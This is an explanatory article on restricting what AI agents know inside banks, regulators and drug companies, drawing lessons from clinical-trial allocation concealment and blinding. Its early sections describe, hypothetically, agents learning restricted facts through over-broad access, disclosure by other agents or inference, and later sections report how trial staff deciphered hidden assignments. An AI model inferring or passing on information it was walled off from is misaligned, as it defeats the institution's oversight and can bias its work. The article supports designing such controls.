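# Limiting what AI agents can know inside sensitive institutions: lessons from blinding and interim-data confidentiality in clinical trials

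## What does it mean to keep information from an AI agent inside an institution?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as searching files, querying databases or sending messages. Hospitals, drug companies, banks and ministries now let agents work on their internal records, so they must decide what each agent may know. People who run clinical trials have dealt with a similar problem since at least the 1960s. During a trial, they keep most staff, including senior and honest staff, from knowing which treatment each patient is getting or which treatment is ahead. They have learned a good deal about how such arrangements work and fail, and some of it may help institutions that now give part of the same work to agents.

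### How information reaches an agent

A language model writes its output in pieces, each roughly a word or part of a word. It chooses each piece using its context, which is all the text it has at that moment. An agent adds tools to this process. The software around the model gives it a task and a list of tools, and the model writes a request, such as a database query. The software runs the query and adds the result to the context. The model continues from there, perhaps with another query, until it produces an answer or an action. *AI Agents in Clinical Development*, a book chapter on agents in drug trials, describes typical jobs such as fetching the right amendment to a trial's protocol or checking that the written account of a patient's side effect matches the case data.

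Text enters an agent's context by several routes. The institution writes standing instructions, the agent retrieves files, and its tools return results. Many agents also keep notes between sessions. Software stores these notes and puts them back into the context later, so something an agent read in March for one task can turn up in June during another. Agents also receive messages from people and other agents, and any of these messages may carry material from the sender's context.

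Microsoft's *The Making of a Frontier Firm*, published in May 2026, describes an agent that handles payment inquiries at BNY, the Bank of New York Mellon. A funds manager in Hong Kong emails at night New York time to ask why a transfer has not settled. The agent reads the message, assesses its urgency, pulls records from several systems, drafts a reply and queues it for a human manager to review. When it starts drafting, its context contains the email, the bank's instructions and everything those systems returned, which may include details it should not use in a reply to this client.

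Nothing inside the model isolates one part of the context from the rest. An instruction to disregard certain account notes is more text in the same context. The model may well leave the notes out of its reply, but they still go into the computation behind every later word, and they can shift an estimate, a choice of what to mention, or the tone. A reviewer who reads the draft can't tell whether they did. A permission is a rule about what an agent may read or do, enforced by software outside the model. It can keep the notes from entering the context at all.

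An agent can "know" something either because the text is in its context or because training has built it into the model. A developer who trains a model on an institution's documents can leave traces of them in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and file permissions don't restrict access to those traces. An institution that runs a vendor's model on its own files usually controls the context but not the training.

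### Where agents already work

BNY calls its AI agents "digital employees" and gives each one a login, a number in the corporate directory and a human supervisor. According to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025), one digital employee can be a bundle of several agents, and the login and email address are there so that "it can essentially operate as a human would inside the environment". The bank had dozens of them in June 2025 and nearly 140 by the time of Microsoft's account. Other banks use the technology at larger volume. Barclays runs 120,000 client emails a day through Anthropic's Claude, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic's Claude to Work* (2026).

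The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines may go on sale, is a government example closely related to clinical trials. In December 2025 it offered AI agents to all its employees for voluntary use in work that includes inspections and the review of products before they reach the market. Its reviewers handle confidential data from competing companies. The agency announced that the models do not train on what staff enter or on what companies submit. That assurance covers the models' parameters, but an institution must still decide what may enter an agent's context while a reviewer is at work.

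The FDA's programme has since lost several of its leaders, including the commissioner who promoted it, but his acting successor called AI a top priority (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). In November 2026 the FDA was still describing AI tools for its employees, now under the name "super intelligence", a term that an executive order prescribes for federal agencies.

### Need-to-know, partitions and three ways they fail

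Need-to-know is the principle that people or agents get access only to the information a task requires, whatever their rank or trustworthiness. BNY applies a similar principle. *Digital Workers Have Arrived in Banking* (Bousquette, 2025) describes two kinds of digital employee at the bank, one that repairs weaknesses in code and one that validates payment instructions. Each kind can run as a few dozen copies, and the bank confines each copy to one team so that none has access across the company. In the same article, Derek Waldron, chief analytics officer at JPMorgan Chase, said that how much access to give an agent was an open question, which he expected to work out case by case.

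A partition keeps one body of information from certain people or agents in the same institution. Banks have long kept one between the staff who advise on a takeover and the staff who trade shares, because a trader who knew of the deal could profit from it unlawfully. If both teams use agents, the partition can fail in three ways.

The trading agent may have access it should not have. For example, someone sets up its file search to cover a shared drive that contains the takeover team's folder, and an ordinary query about the target company returns the deal papers.

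An agent can also learn restricted information from another agent or a person who already has it. Suppose the trading agent asks the takeover team's agent, which is entitled to everything in the folder, for a free meeting slot. The takeover team's agent replies that Thursday is taken up by talks with the target, and names the company. A person might also disclose information by pasting a confidential memo into a request.

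The third way is inference, working out hidden information from information the agent is allowed to see. The trading agent notices that the bank's analysts have stopped publishing on one company and that a team of takeover lawyers has booked rooms for a month, so it concludes that a deal is near.

These leaks need different remedies. Tighter permissions would have stopped the file search but not the careless reply, because the agent that sent it was allowed to have the information. Inference is harder still to deal with, because the trading agent was allowed to read every fact it used, and a log of its reading would show nothing wrong. An institution that checks only permissions can therefore miss that the trading side has learned of the deal.

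### What a clinical trial hides

A randomised trial compares treatments by using chance to decide which patients receive which treatment. The company or body responsible for the trial is its sponsor. The treatment groups are its arms; in a simple trial, one arm gets the new drug and the other gets a placebo, a dummy that looks the same. If chance alone decides the assignment, patients in the two arms should be alike on average in age, severity of illness and everything else, including things nobody measured. Statisticians can calculate how large a difference in outcomes chance is likely to produce, and a larger difference points to the treatment.

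This reasoning holds only as long as nobody makes the arms less alike, deliberately or not. Trials guard against this by withholding information at three points.

Allocation concealment keeps the next treatment assignment in a trial hidden until a patient has irrevocably joined. If a doctor knew that the next patient would get the placebo, she might hold back someone very ill and enrol a healthier patient instead. Enough such choices would leave the trial's arms with different kinds of patients. The *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* by Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues (2025), a guide to writing trial protocols, includes a checklist item on whether the people who enrol patients will have access to the random sequence. It also tells planners to put some details of how they built the sequence in a separate document that those people cannot see, because the details would make the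 sequence easier to predict.

After enrolment, blinding hides the treatment assignments from the patients, their clinicians, the outcome assessors, the sponsor, or several of these at once. A patient who knows she has the real drug may report feeling better, and an assessor who knows it may score a borderline scan more favourably. Unblinding happens when someone meant to be blinded learns or correctly infers an assignment or a comparison of the arms. Some unblinding is legitimate, as when a doctor treating an emergency must know what the patient has taken. Under the same checklist, planners set out in advance when unblinding is allowed and how it is done.

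Trials also restrict access to interim results, which compare the arms while the trial is still running. Someone has to review these results so that the trial can be stopped early if the drug is killing patients. An independent data monitoring committee (DMC) does this and recommends whether the trial should continue, though the sponsor makes the final decision. In its draft guidance for sponsors, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), the FDA advises that generally only the committee and the statisticians who prepare the interim comparisons should see them. This applies even to trials without blinding, where doctors and patients know the individual treatments at their own hospital but usually cannot see the combined comparison across all hospitals.

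Some data from running trials goes to recipients other than a DMC. In April 2026 the FDA reported that it had received signals from an AstraZeneca trial in real time, through the company Paradigm Health, under criteria agreed with the sponsor in advance. The agency was seeking comments on a wider pilot. If the practice spreads, more systems will handle data from unfinished trials, and someone will have to decide which data each system may access.

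### Why the comparison with trials is apt

Clinical trials keep interim results secret mainly because knowing them can bias the judgement of even honest people. Like most secrecy rules, this also guards against deliberate misuse, since an employee who knew the interim result could trade on it. An advisory group to the US National Heart Institute proposed formal monitoring committees in 1967. According to the FDA, the group recognised that people closely involved in designing and running a trial could not be expected to be fully objective about its interim data, and so should not see the unblinded figures. An investigator who has heard that the drug is outperforming the control may, without falsifying anything, try a little harder to keep some patients in the trial or interpret an unclear symptom differently.

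Withholding information from a party can also benefit that party. Suppose a rival's trial reports an unexpected danger when a sponsor is halfway through its own trial. If the sponsor has not seen its interim results, it can change the protocol in response without being accused of tailoring the change to favour its drug. It loses that freedom once it has seen the results, however honourable its motives. The FDA lists this among the reasons for keeping the data monitoring committee independent.

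Even if an AI agent can be trusted not to disclose confidential information, an institution may have reason to withhold it. A company might establish that its safety-review agent never passes on a confidential figure, but the agent could still write a different assessment because the figure was in its context. The trial rules grew out of experience with people, so experiments are needed to find out whether such information influences models as much as it does people, or in the same direction. The rules still show why an institution has to ask which facts would change the agent's work, as well as which facts the agent might disclose.

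### One trial, five agents

Suppose a drug company has five AI agents working on a blinded trial that compares a new drug with a placebo at many hospitals.

- The recruitment agent searches hospital records for suitable patients, so it needs the records and the entry criteria. If it knew the next assignment, it could put forward healthier patients whenever the drug was due.
- The safety-review agent judges whether a patient's illness may be a side effect, for which it needs the medical history and the course of the illness. Knowing the patient's arm could lead it to blame the drug for an event that it would have put down to chance under placebo.
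- The drug-supply agent keeps the hospitals stocked and needs to know which numbered packs hold the drug and which the placebo. The harmful addition would be patient outcomes, because packs and outcomes together yield the interim result.
- The interim-statistics agent prepares the comparison for the DMC and needs both assignments and outcomes. Harm would follow if it learned of changes to the trial that the company was considering and began to advise on them, with the result already in its context.
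- The investor-communications agent drafts announcements and answers shareholders from published and approved facts. If it knew the interim result, its drafts could become more confident or more guarded, and attentive readers would have a clue.

The company is invented, but some of the jobs are real. The Duke Clinical Research Institute's *AI in Clinical Development Think Tank Meeting Brief* (2026) says participants considered it low-risk to use language models to screen health records for trial patients, because such tools do not affect a trial's endpoints or causal reasoning. That judgement is fair as long as the agent cannot see the next patient's treatment assignment. In November 2026 Oracle introduced agents that combine data from several trial systems, spot operational problems and recommend actions for people to approve. The trial-software firm eClinical Solutions used its first agents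 mainly for data processing, according to the trade publication Drug Discovery and Development.

The needs of the five also conflict with the partition. Safety review is the clearest case, because a reviewer sometimes cannot judge a pattern of illness without knowing which treatment each participant received. The FDA accepts that a safety review body may see unblinded data, usually only for particular events, and suggests a firewall between that body and the people who run the trial.

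The agents also share information with each other. Suppose the supply agent asks the statistics agent how many packs to order for the trial's second year, and the statistics agent answers that a small order will be enough. That answer is a disclosure, even though it contains no patient's data. The supply agent cuts the order. The investor-communications agent, which may read the purchasing records because shareholders ask about costs, sees the cut and infers that the trial is likely to stop early. Every permission has worked as the company set it, but the agent writing the next draft for shareholders has in effect learned something about the interim result.

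## How do trials hide the next assignment, and how has it been discovered?

A doctor who recruits patients for a trial often has to learn which treatment each will get, if only because she gives it. Allocation concealment only delays that knowledge until the patient's enrollment is final.

Hiding the next assignment is a practice as old as the modern trial. *Mechanisms and direction of allocation bias in randomised clinical trials* (Paludan-Müller, Laursen and Hróbjartsson, 2016) describes how the UK Medical Research Council hid assignments in its 1948 trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis. Bradford Hill, the trial's statistician, drew up random numbers for each hospital, and the details went into sealed envelopes with only the hospital's name and a number on the outside. *Allocation concealment in randomised trials* (Schulz and Grimes, 2002) opens with a quoted argument that the trial deserves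 its fame more for these precautions than for its random numbers.

### From a random list to a single assignment

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting finished trials, divides random assignment into three steps. First, someone generates the random sequence, usually on a computer. Second, someone builds the mechanism that will hide it, for example by sealing each assignment in a numbered envelope or loading the list into a system that recruiters cannot search. Third, recruiters check that a patient is eligible, explain the trial, obtain her consent and enrol her. The mechanism reveals only her assignment, and only after she is enrolled.

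The order within that last step matters because a doctor who saw the assignment first could still keep the patient out of the trial. Hróbjartsson and colleagues reproduce a surgical protocol that leaves very little room for this. The anaesthetist reveals the assignment only after the patient is under general anaesthetic and every line and catheter is in place.

A random sequence doesn't protect a trial if recruiters can read it in advance. Schulz (1995), in *Subverting Randomization in Controlled Trials*, imagines an investigator who generates a sound sequence and then posts it on a bulletin board. Recruiters could then pick patients to suit each assignment, even though the trial would still be described as randomised.

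The CONSORT guide also recommends that, ideally, whoever generates or conceals the sequence take no part in enrolling or assigning patients. If a team is too small for that, it should lock the sequence away even from the person who generated it, for instance in a safe deposit box in a building that recruiters cannot enter.

Every trial can conceal the next assignment, even when blinding is impossible. A surgeon has to know which operation she is performing, but the trial's organizers can withhold that assignment from her until the patient has joined.

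### Envelopes, containers, pharmacies and telephones

Trials mostly use one of four methods to hide the next assignment. The last column lists the precautions that Schulz and Grimes recommend beyond the minimum.

| Method | Who holds the sequence | How the recruiter gets an assignment | Extra precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed envelopes | Often the recruiting hospital, as a numbered stack | Writes the patient's details on the next envelope, then opens it | Foil or card inside to block bright light; carbon paper that copies the details onto the assignment card |
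| Coded containers | Whoever packed the treatments | Gives the patient the next numbered container | Tamper-proof containers of equal weight and similar appearance |
| Pharmacy control | The pharmacist | Asks the pharmacy for the patient's treatment | Investigators check the randomisation scheme and instruct the pharmacy |
| Central randomisation | A trials office or computer elsewhere | Registers the patient, then receives one assignment | Strict checks that enrolment comes first; trained office staff |

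Envelopes are the weakest of the four because the stack contains every future assignment and often sits with the people who have reason to read it. Securing them takes a lot of work. One team quoted in the CONSORT guide lined its envelopes with foil, wrote each patient's name and birth date on the outside, and filmed the sealed envelope. A second researcher later watched the tapes to confirm that the seals had been intact. A central service avoids most of this work by keeping the list elsewhere and releasing one assignment at a time. The guide recommends central or other third-party assignment, or numbered containers where no outside party is available, and accepts envelopes if somebody monitors them diligently.

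### What doctors admitted in workshops

Over about eight years, Schulz and a colleague ran more than 20 epidemiology workshops, each for 20 to 25 medical residents and junior faculty. They asked participants whether they had ever deciphered an assignment sequence or seen someone else do it. Usually nobody answered until the two promised anonymity. Then one person would own up, and others would speak freely. At each workshop, more than half of the participants described at least one instance.

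Schulz concluded only that deciphering was "something more frequent than a rare occurrence". He couldn't say what share of trials doctors had deciphered, because many participants had worked on several trials, some on more than ten, and he had no total number of trials to divide by. Paludan-Müller and colleagues add that the figure of more than half rests on recollections of informal conversations held in front of other people. Much better evidence is hard to find, though. They screened 3,419 publications and found just three studies, including this one, of how and why recruiters decipher sequences across more than one trial.

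Most of the methods for discovering the next assignment were crude. People read the bulletin board, opened unsealed envelopes, held envelopes up to a light bulb or compared their weight by hand. Some managed to read properly opaque envelopes using the "hot light", an intense lamp in the radiology department.

The better concealment methods rarely came up, but they had failed too, and getting around them sometimes took no ingenuity. In a couple of accounts, physicians phoned a central randomisation office that had otherwise kept the list secure, and the office gave them the next few assignments all at once.

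Another participant had tried to decipher a numbered-container scheme and given up. One evening she saw a light in the principal investigator's office, went in to say hello, and found a senior physician from the same trial searching the files for the assignment sequence. He had not managed to get it any other way. She was impressed by his diligence and helped him look. Schulz recommends locking up the files. She didn't think of the search as something to report, which also shows that an institution can't rely much on colleagues to report one another.

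Pharmacists can undermine randomisation without trying to learn the sequence. One large pharmacy, which charged a project $150 per participant for randomisation, ran out of one of the two drugs over a weekend and gave everybody the other one "to avoid slowing enrollment". Schulz and Grimes know of a second pharmacy that alternated the two treatments, so each assignment could be predicted from the one before. These pharmacists were trying to be helpful, and apparently nobody had explained why the order mattered.

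Schulz did not ask people why they deciphered assignments, but some told him. One doctor wanted experience with vaginal rather than abdominal hysterectomies. Often they had not understood how deciphering assignments would affect the science.

### A hernia trial that changed its method halfway

*Subversion of allocation concealment in a randomised controlled trial* (Kennedy, Torgerson and colleagues, 2017) provides the best evidence of what deciphering assignments does to a trial's data. In the mid-1990s, 28 clinicians at 23 centres in the UK and Ireland enrolled 654 patients in a trial of a new hernia operation. For the first 327 patients, they used sealed, numbered envelopes at their own hospitals. For the rest, they telephoned the trial's office with each patient's details and received an assignment from a computer.

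The organisers became suspicious because of the patients' ages. The new operation was likely to need a longer general anaesthetic, so surgeons might think it less suitable for older, frailer patients. During the envelope period, patients assigned to the new operation had a median age of 59, compared with 63 in the control arm, a gap larger than chance would usually produce (p < 0.01). The gap was concentrated among patients recruited by three of the five clinicians who had recruited the most.

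| | Envelopes: median age, new operation / control | Telephone: median age, new operation / control |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 59 / 63 | 59 / 57 |
| Clinician 3 | 57 / 72 | 61 / 70 (two patients in each arm) |
| Clinician 4 | 33 / 69 | 63 / 65 |
| Clinician 5 | 47 / 72 | 57 / 62 |

Clinician 4 enrolled 26 patients with the envelopes, 13 in each arm, and the median ages of the two groups were 36 years apart. One surgeon never used envelopes 3, 11 and 16, and used others out of order, giving the 15th to 20th patients envelopes 14, 18, 20, 24, 22 and 23. How the clinicians chose is less clear. Kennedy and colleagues doubt that swapping the order explains much, because the skipped envelope and the one used held different assignments in only two of five such cases. Opening envelopes early and then deciding whom to enrol would leave no trace in the numbering. The organisers excluded the three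 clinicians' results from the final analysis.

After the switch to the telephone, the overall difference was small enough to be chance (p = 0.37). This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the telephone, because the office's computer also balanced the arms by age. It used minimisation, a method that tends to put each new patient in whichever arm keeps chosen characteristics most even. Clinician 3 also enrolled only four more patients, too few to support any conclusion. But neither point gives an innocent explanation for what happened during the envelope period, and the large gaps for clinicians 4 and 5 disappeared after the switch.

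Few trials change method midway, so most suspected cases are less clear. Berger (2005) collected 30 suspected cases in *Selection Bias and Covariate Imbalances in Randomized Clinical Trials*, including a trial of heparin after heart attacks and the Canadian National Breast Cancer Screening Study. According to *A roadmap to using randomization in clinical trials*, it is generally impossible to prove that this kind of bias affected a particular study.

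One of Berger's 30 trials, the NINDS trial of the clot-dissolving drug alteplase for stroke, still draws scrutiny. Garg, Torrealba-Acosta and colleagues, including Berger, point out in *A methodological assessment of randomization integrity in alteplase for acute ischemic stroke* (2025) that staff opened 16 of the emergency envelopes attached to the drug packs. Eight of those openings had no recorded safety reason, and several differences between the arms favoured alteplase. This evidence is enough for suspicion but well short of proof. When the team removed this trial and one other suspect trial from the pooled results, the estimated benefit fell from 3 percentage points to 1, though both estimates were compatible with no benefit.

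### Deducing the next assignment from earlier ones

Hiding the allocation list is not enough if recruiters can predict the next assignment from past ones. Brown (2006) reports in *Minimisation* that her trials unit asked 25 clinicians and research nurses whether they predicted treatment assignments. Twenty-one said no, and their reasons included not knowing it was possible. The other four, or 16%, kept a log of past assignments. The literature often cites the percentage without mentioning that it represents four people, too few to show how common the habit is. The survey does show that some recruiters do it, and their reasons were benign: some patients would benefit more from one treatment or could travel to it more easily. An AI recruitment agent with access to an unblinded trial's enrolment records would have the same information without the effort of keeping a log.

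The log is useful because trials tend to assign treatments in blocks, which are short stretches of the sequence that contain equal numbers of each treatment in random order. A block of four, for example, has two patients on treatment A and two on treatment B. Blocks keep the arms level, whereas tossing a coin for each patient could easily leave one arm of a small trial much larger than the other. But once a block has used both of its As, the remaining assignments in it must be B.

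Suppose a recruiter knows that the blocks have four places and knows every past assignment. Six orders are possible, all equally likely.

| Order within the block | Assignments she can deduce with certainty |
|---|---|
| AABB | Third and fourth |
| BBAA | Third and fourth |
| ABAB | Fourth |
| ABBA | Fourth |
| BAAB | Fourth |
| BABA | Fourth |

The six orders contain 24 assignments between them, and she can deduce 8 of these, which is a third.

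The same reasoning works for any block of 2*m* places, with *m* As and *m* Bs. An A is certain in advance only if it comes after the last B. The *m* Bs create *m* + 1 gaps in which any given A could fall: before the first B, between two neighbouring Bs, or after the last. Each gap is equally likely, so the A falls after the last B with probability 1/(*m* + 1). The same is true of each B with respect to the As, so on average 1/(*m* + 1) of all assignments are certain in advance. That is half for blocks of two, a third for blocks of four and a quarter for blocks of six.

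All of this depends on knowing what earlier patients received, so it is mainly a problem in unblinded trials. Recruiters in a blinded trial may still be able to guess past assignments from side effects.

Recruiters in at least one trial seem to have predicted upcoming assignments despite central randomisation. *Allocation concealment in randomised controlled trials* (Clark, Fairhurst and Torgerson, 2016) describes a study of rehabilitation after hip fracture that assigned patients by telephone, in blocks of six. Partway through, somebody worked out the block size, and recruiters began to select patients accordingly. Kennedy and colleagues, who cite the same case, say only that predictable blocks were the probable cause. The telephone office may have followed its procedure correctly, since anyone who knew the block size could use past assignments to help predict the next.

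The same article describes a trial of extra oxygen for premature babies with an eye disease. At some centres, recruitment dropped after a baby was assigned to oxygen. The clinicians had not seen any hidden assignments, but they expected the control treatment to come next and held back babies for whom they thought it was a poor choice.

### What random block sizes fix

Schulz advised varying the block size at random in unblinded trials. Suppose the sizes are two and four, and the first two patients get A and then B. That may be a complete block of two or half a block of four, so the recruiter can't be sure which treatment comes next.

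Even when block sizes vary randomly, a recruiter can sometimes predict the next assignment with certainty. If the first two patients in a block both get A, a recruiter who knows that blocks contain either two or four patients can tell that the next two will get B. *Properties of permuted-block randomization in clinical trials* (1988) analyzes this problem mathematically. Random block sizes reduce the bias from predictions made with certainty, but they eliminate it only if investigators do not know which sizes are possible.

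Good guesses are much harder to prevent. A recruiter can count the assignments at her hospital so far and guess that the next patient will go to whichever arm has fewer patients. She doesn't need to know the block size, because every block ends with the arms equal. Many trials run separate blocks at each hospital. In those trials, if she guesses at random whenever the arms are equal, she will be right about 71% of the time with blocks of four and 68% with blocks of six, compared with 50% by chance.

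With an equal mix of blocks of two and four, she guesses 72% of assignments correctly, slightly more than with blocks of four alone. This fits Clark, Fairhurst and Torgerson's warning that adding blocks of two, a common precaution, makes assignments easier to predict.

In *A review found small variable blocking schemes may not protect against selection*, Clark, Burke and colleagues (2021) checked 179 unblinded trials from four leading medical journals for signs that recruiters were exploiting predictable assignments. If chance alone had formed the arms, the age differences between them should have varied from trial to trial by a predictable amount. In the 14 trials with fixed blocks of four and usable data, 62% of the variation was beyond what chance would explain. The figure was 40% for 13 trials with varied blocks that included twos, although that result could itself be chance (p = 0.07).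 It was zero for 27 other trials whose blocks were all larger than two, and for the eight that used coin-toss randomisation. The groups are small and an age difference is only a hint of selection by recruiters, but the excess variation appeared where the next assignment was easiest to predict.

Specialists disagree about the remedy. Clark, Fairhurst and Torgerson favour unrestricted randomisation, the equivalent of tossing a coin for each patient, in trials of more than 100 patients, because recruiters cannot predict the next assignment by counting earlier ones. Berger (2016), in *Risk of selection bias in randomized trials*, calls it incorrect to treat this method as a solution. His book explains that a trial can eliminate all prediction but then becomes open to what he calls chronological bias. If the patients who join late differ from those who joined early, an unlucky run of tosses can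 give one arm too many of either.

### How much it distorts results

In 1995 Schulz and three co-authors compared 250 trials from 33 pooled analyses. Trials with inadequate concealment exaggerated the odds ratio by 30% to 40% on average. (The odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in the two arms.) This finding made poor concealment one of the most feared flaws in a trial.

Later estimates are much smaller. Paludan-Müller and colleagues cite a 2012 overview of seven such studies that found an average exaggeration of 7% in trials with inadequate or unclear concealment, and more where the outcome depended on someone's judgement. They also suggest that the early studies may not have fully separated concealment from blinding, so part of the exaggeration may have come from other weaknesses in the same trials.

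A given trial may be off by more than the 7% average. Recruiters who prefer the new treatment can push the result in either direction. One who wants the treatment to look good will give it to the patients with the best prospects, while one who wants to do right by her patients will give it to the sickest, who need it most, and so make it look worse than it is. Paludan-Müller and colleagues hypothesize, plausibly, that these errors partly cancel across many trials. Because the error can go either way, a reader who knows only that a trial's assignments leaked cannot tell which way to correct its result.

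### Current guidance and practice

The current rules date from 2025. Block sizes belong in the separate, restricted document that Hróbjartsson and colleagues ask for. Planners may describe coin-toss randomisation openly in the protocol, since knowing the method does not help anyone predict the next assignment. For finished trials, the *CONSORT 2025 statement* replaces the 2010 version. Under its accompanying guide, authors should report the block sizes, whether the people running the trial learned them, and whether those who enrolled patients could see the sequence. Well-monitored envelopes are still acceptable under the guide, but Kennedy and colleagues want them abandoned "forthwith" unless there is no alternative.

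Concealment had been slow to improve before these rules. Clark, Fairhurst and Torgerson checked 79 trials published in four leading journals in the summer of 2015 and judged concealment inadequate in 19%, compared with 18% in a 2002 review of the same journals. Of those 15 trials, seven used envelopes, seven used small blocks at each site and one used both.

One trial in the sample tested a programme for resisting sexual assault, assigning women in blocks of two at three centres. With that design the arms can differ by at most three people, but they differed by 12. When asked, the investigators confirmed that ten participants had ended up in the wrong arm, all of them in the arm that received the programme.

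## How do people work out who received which treatment without seeing the code?

Allocation concealment only has to last until a patient joins the trial, but blinding has to continue for months afterwards, while the patient swallows, tastes and reacts to the hidden treatment. Even if the organisers keep the code, the list that links patients to treatments, locked away the whole time, people can still work out parts of it.

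### Clues in the body and in the paperwork

Side effects are the obvious clue. If a drug makes most people sweat, a patient who wakes up drenched can guess that she is taking it, and so can her nurse. Trialists call this functional unblinding. Benefits can be a clue too, since a patient whose pain vanishes within a week will suspect, rightly or wrongly, that she got the real drug. Doctors can also infer the treatment from laboratory values. If a trial tests a cholesterol-lowering drug and a routine blood test shows that a patient's level has dropped by a third since she joined, her doctor can be fairly sure that she is taking the drug.

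Supply arrangements can also reveal who received which treatment. Packs of blinded medicine typically carry a kit number and no drug name. If the factory numbered all the drug packs before the placebo packs, unblinding one patient can reveal what others are taking. A doctor who learns in an emergency that kit 212 held the drug also knows that everyone with a lower number is on the drug. Drug and placebo packs from different production runs may have different expiry dates, which two patients in a waiting room can compare. If staff hear that the placebo has run short, and one patient's visit has to wait for a delivery while the others go ahead, they know that patient is on placebo.

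Automatic messages can also reveal treatments. In the WISE trial of exercises after a broken wrist, patients and hospital staff have to know the treatment, so an email confirms each assignment to the hospital. But the chief investigator is supposed to stay blinded to the treatments of patients at other hospitals, according to the trial's protocol, *Progressive resistance and flexibility exercises versus usual care advice for improving pain*. Anyone who added the chief investigator to the wrong mailing list would end that blinding without noticing.

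It's unclear how often mistakes like these happen. The alteplase stroke trial, with its opened emergency envelopes, is one documented case of operational unblinding.

### Volunteers who tasted their capsules

The best-known case of participants breaking the blind themselves comes from a trial at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), reported in *Ascorbic Acid for the Common Cold* (1975). Karlowski, Chalmers and colleagues gave 311 NIH employees capsules of vitamin C or a placebo of lactose, a milk sugar. The volunteers took six capsules a day for up to nine months, plus six extra a day for the first five days of any cold. The daily and extra capsules could each be vitamin C (3 grams a day) or placebo, so there were four groups.

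The team had hurried to start before the autumn cold season and had no time to get a placebo made that people couldn't tell from vitamin C. They used lactose, which is sweet, whereas vitamin C is sour. The researchers had not expected so many well-informed volunteers to taste what was in the capsules. A companion paper, *A Controlled Clinical Trial of Ascorbic Acid for the Common Cold* (Lewis, Karlowski and colleagues, 1975), reports that the first hint of trouble was a higher dropout rate in the placebo group. By the end, 44% of that group had dropped out, compared with 34% of those on vitamin C.

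At the end of the trial, the researchers asked the 190 people who had completed it what they thought was in their daily capsules. Eighty-eight didn't know. Of the 102 who guessed, 79 were right, compared with the roughly half expected by chance. The researchers then compared how long colds lasted in people who had guessed correctly and in people they considered still blinded.

| Everyday capsules | Extra capsules during colds | All colds: mean days (number) | "Blinded" | "Unblinded" |
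|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | Placebo | 7.1 (65) | 6.3 (30) | 8.6 (16) |
| Placebo | Vitamin C | 6.5 (56) | 6.7 (18) | 4.7 (15) |
| Vitamin C | Placebo | 6.7 (52) | 6.4 (14) | 7.0 (8) |
| Vitamin C | Vitamin C | 5.9 (76) | 6.5 (30) | 4.8 (13) |

Across all volunteers, the full dose seemed to shorten a cold by about a day. The difference was nearly four days among the "unblinded" volunteers, and there was none among the "blinded" ones. Karlowski and colleagues concluded that the broken blind could explain the benefit as well as the vitamin could. The trial became a standard textbook example of why blinding matters.

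The example is less clear than the textbooks suggest, because the volunteers guessed their treatment after they had had their colds. Someone who got over a cold quickly might have concluded that she was on the vitamin. Lewis and colleagues found signs of this among placebo takers who had never tasted their capsules, since those who had caught colds were more likely to guess placebo. They also found that people on placebo who believed they were taking vitamin C had fewer colds than people on vitamin C who believed they were taking placebo. This could be because the belief reduced the colds that people noticed and reported, or because having fewer colds led people to the belief.

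Hemilä (1996), in *Vitamin C, the Placebo Effect, and the Common Cold*, rejected the placebo explanation altogether. He pointed out that the split into "blinded" and "unblinded" left out 105 of the 249 colds, and that the full dose shortened those colds too, from 7.2 days to 5.8. He also noted that the extra capsules helped more than the everyday ones, even though he estimated that only 11 people really knew what their extra capsules were, compared with 56 for the everyday ones. If suggestion were responsible, the everyday capsules should have had the larger effect.

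That last point is hard to answer, but Lewis and colleagues report that people who had learned their treatment by tasting it had shorter, milder colds if it was vitamin C and longer, worse ones if it was placebo, as suggestion would predict. Suggestion probably accounts for some of the difference, but this trial can't show how much. The overall benefit of the full dose was also barely distinguishable from chance (p = 0.046). Hemilä and Chalker, who favour the vitamin, give that figure in *Bias against Vitamin C in Mainstream Medicine* (2022). They also cite a 1972 trial with a much better placebo. When its organisers asked 30 people to taste both tablets and pick out the vitamin, 16 chose the placebo. Participants in that trial could not tell which tablet they were taking, yet those on the vitamin spent 30% fewer days confined to the house.

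### Adding up side effects

MDMA, also known as ecstasy, changes how people feel for several hours, so matching the taste of the placebo could not have hidden who received which treatment in trials of the drug for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). *MDMA-assisted therapy for moderate to severe PTSD* (Mitchell, Ot’alora G. and colleagues, 2023) reports the second of two large trials by the company Lykos Therapeutics. Researchers randomly assigned 53 people to MDMA and 51 to an inactive placebo. Everyone had the same psychotherapy, including three eight-hour sessions on the drug or the placebo. Symptom scores fell by 23.7 points with MDMA and 14.8 with placebo.

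The paper lists how often each side effect occurred in each arm, which is enough to calculate what an observer could infer. Bayes' rule gives the method:

odds after a sign = odds before it × (rate of the sign with MDMA ÷ rate with placebo)

Before any signs appear, the odds that a given participant received MDMA are about 1 to 1. Suppose she then reports four common side effects.

| Sign | MDMA arm | Placebo arm | Ratio | Odds of MDMA so far | Probability |
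|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle tightness | 58.5% | 25.5% | 2.3 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| Nausea | 45.3% | 21.6% | 2.1 | 4.8 to 1 | 83% |
| Decreased appetite | 35.8% | 9.8% | 3.7 | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| Heavy sweating | 34.0% | 5.9% | 5.8 | 102 to 1 | 99% |

Muscle tightness alone means little, since a quarter of the placebo arm had it too. With all four signs, the observer is almost certain.

The calculation somewhat overstates how certain the observer can be, because it treats the signs as independent within each arm. People who feel sick usually don't want to eat, so loss of appetite adds less evidence than the table shows. But even if the observer ignores appetite, the other three signs give a probability of 97%.

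The absence of signs is weaker evidence, because many people on MDMA don't experience any given one of these effects. Someone with none of the four has an 84% chance of being on placebo, so a participant on placebo should be less sure of her treatment than a participant on MDMA.

Participants did differ in this way in the survey at the end of the trial. In the MDMA arm, 49 of 52 people (94%) guessed correctly, as did 33 of 44 (75%) in the placebo arm. But 79% of the MDMA arm were certain that they had received the drug, while only 43% of the placebo arm were certain that they had not. Most people on placebo said they had felt no effect. Nearly half of all participants had taken MDMA before, so they had some idea of what to expect.

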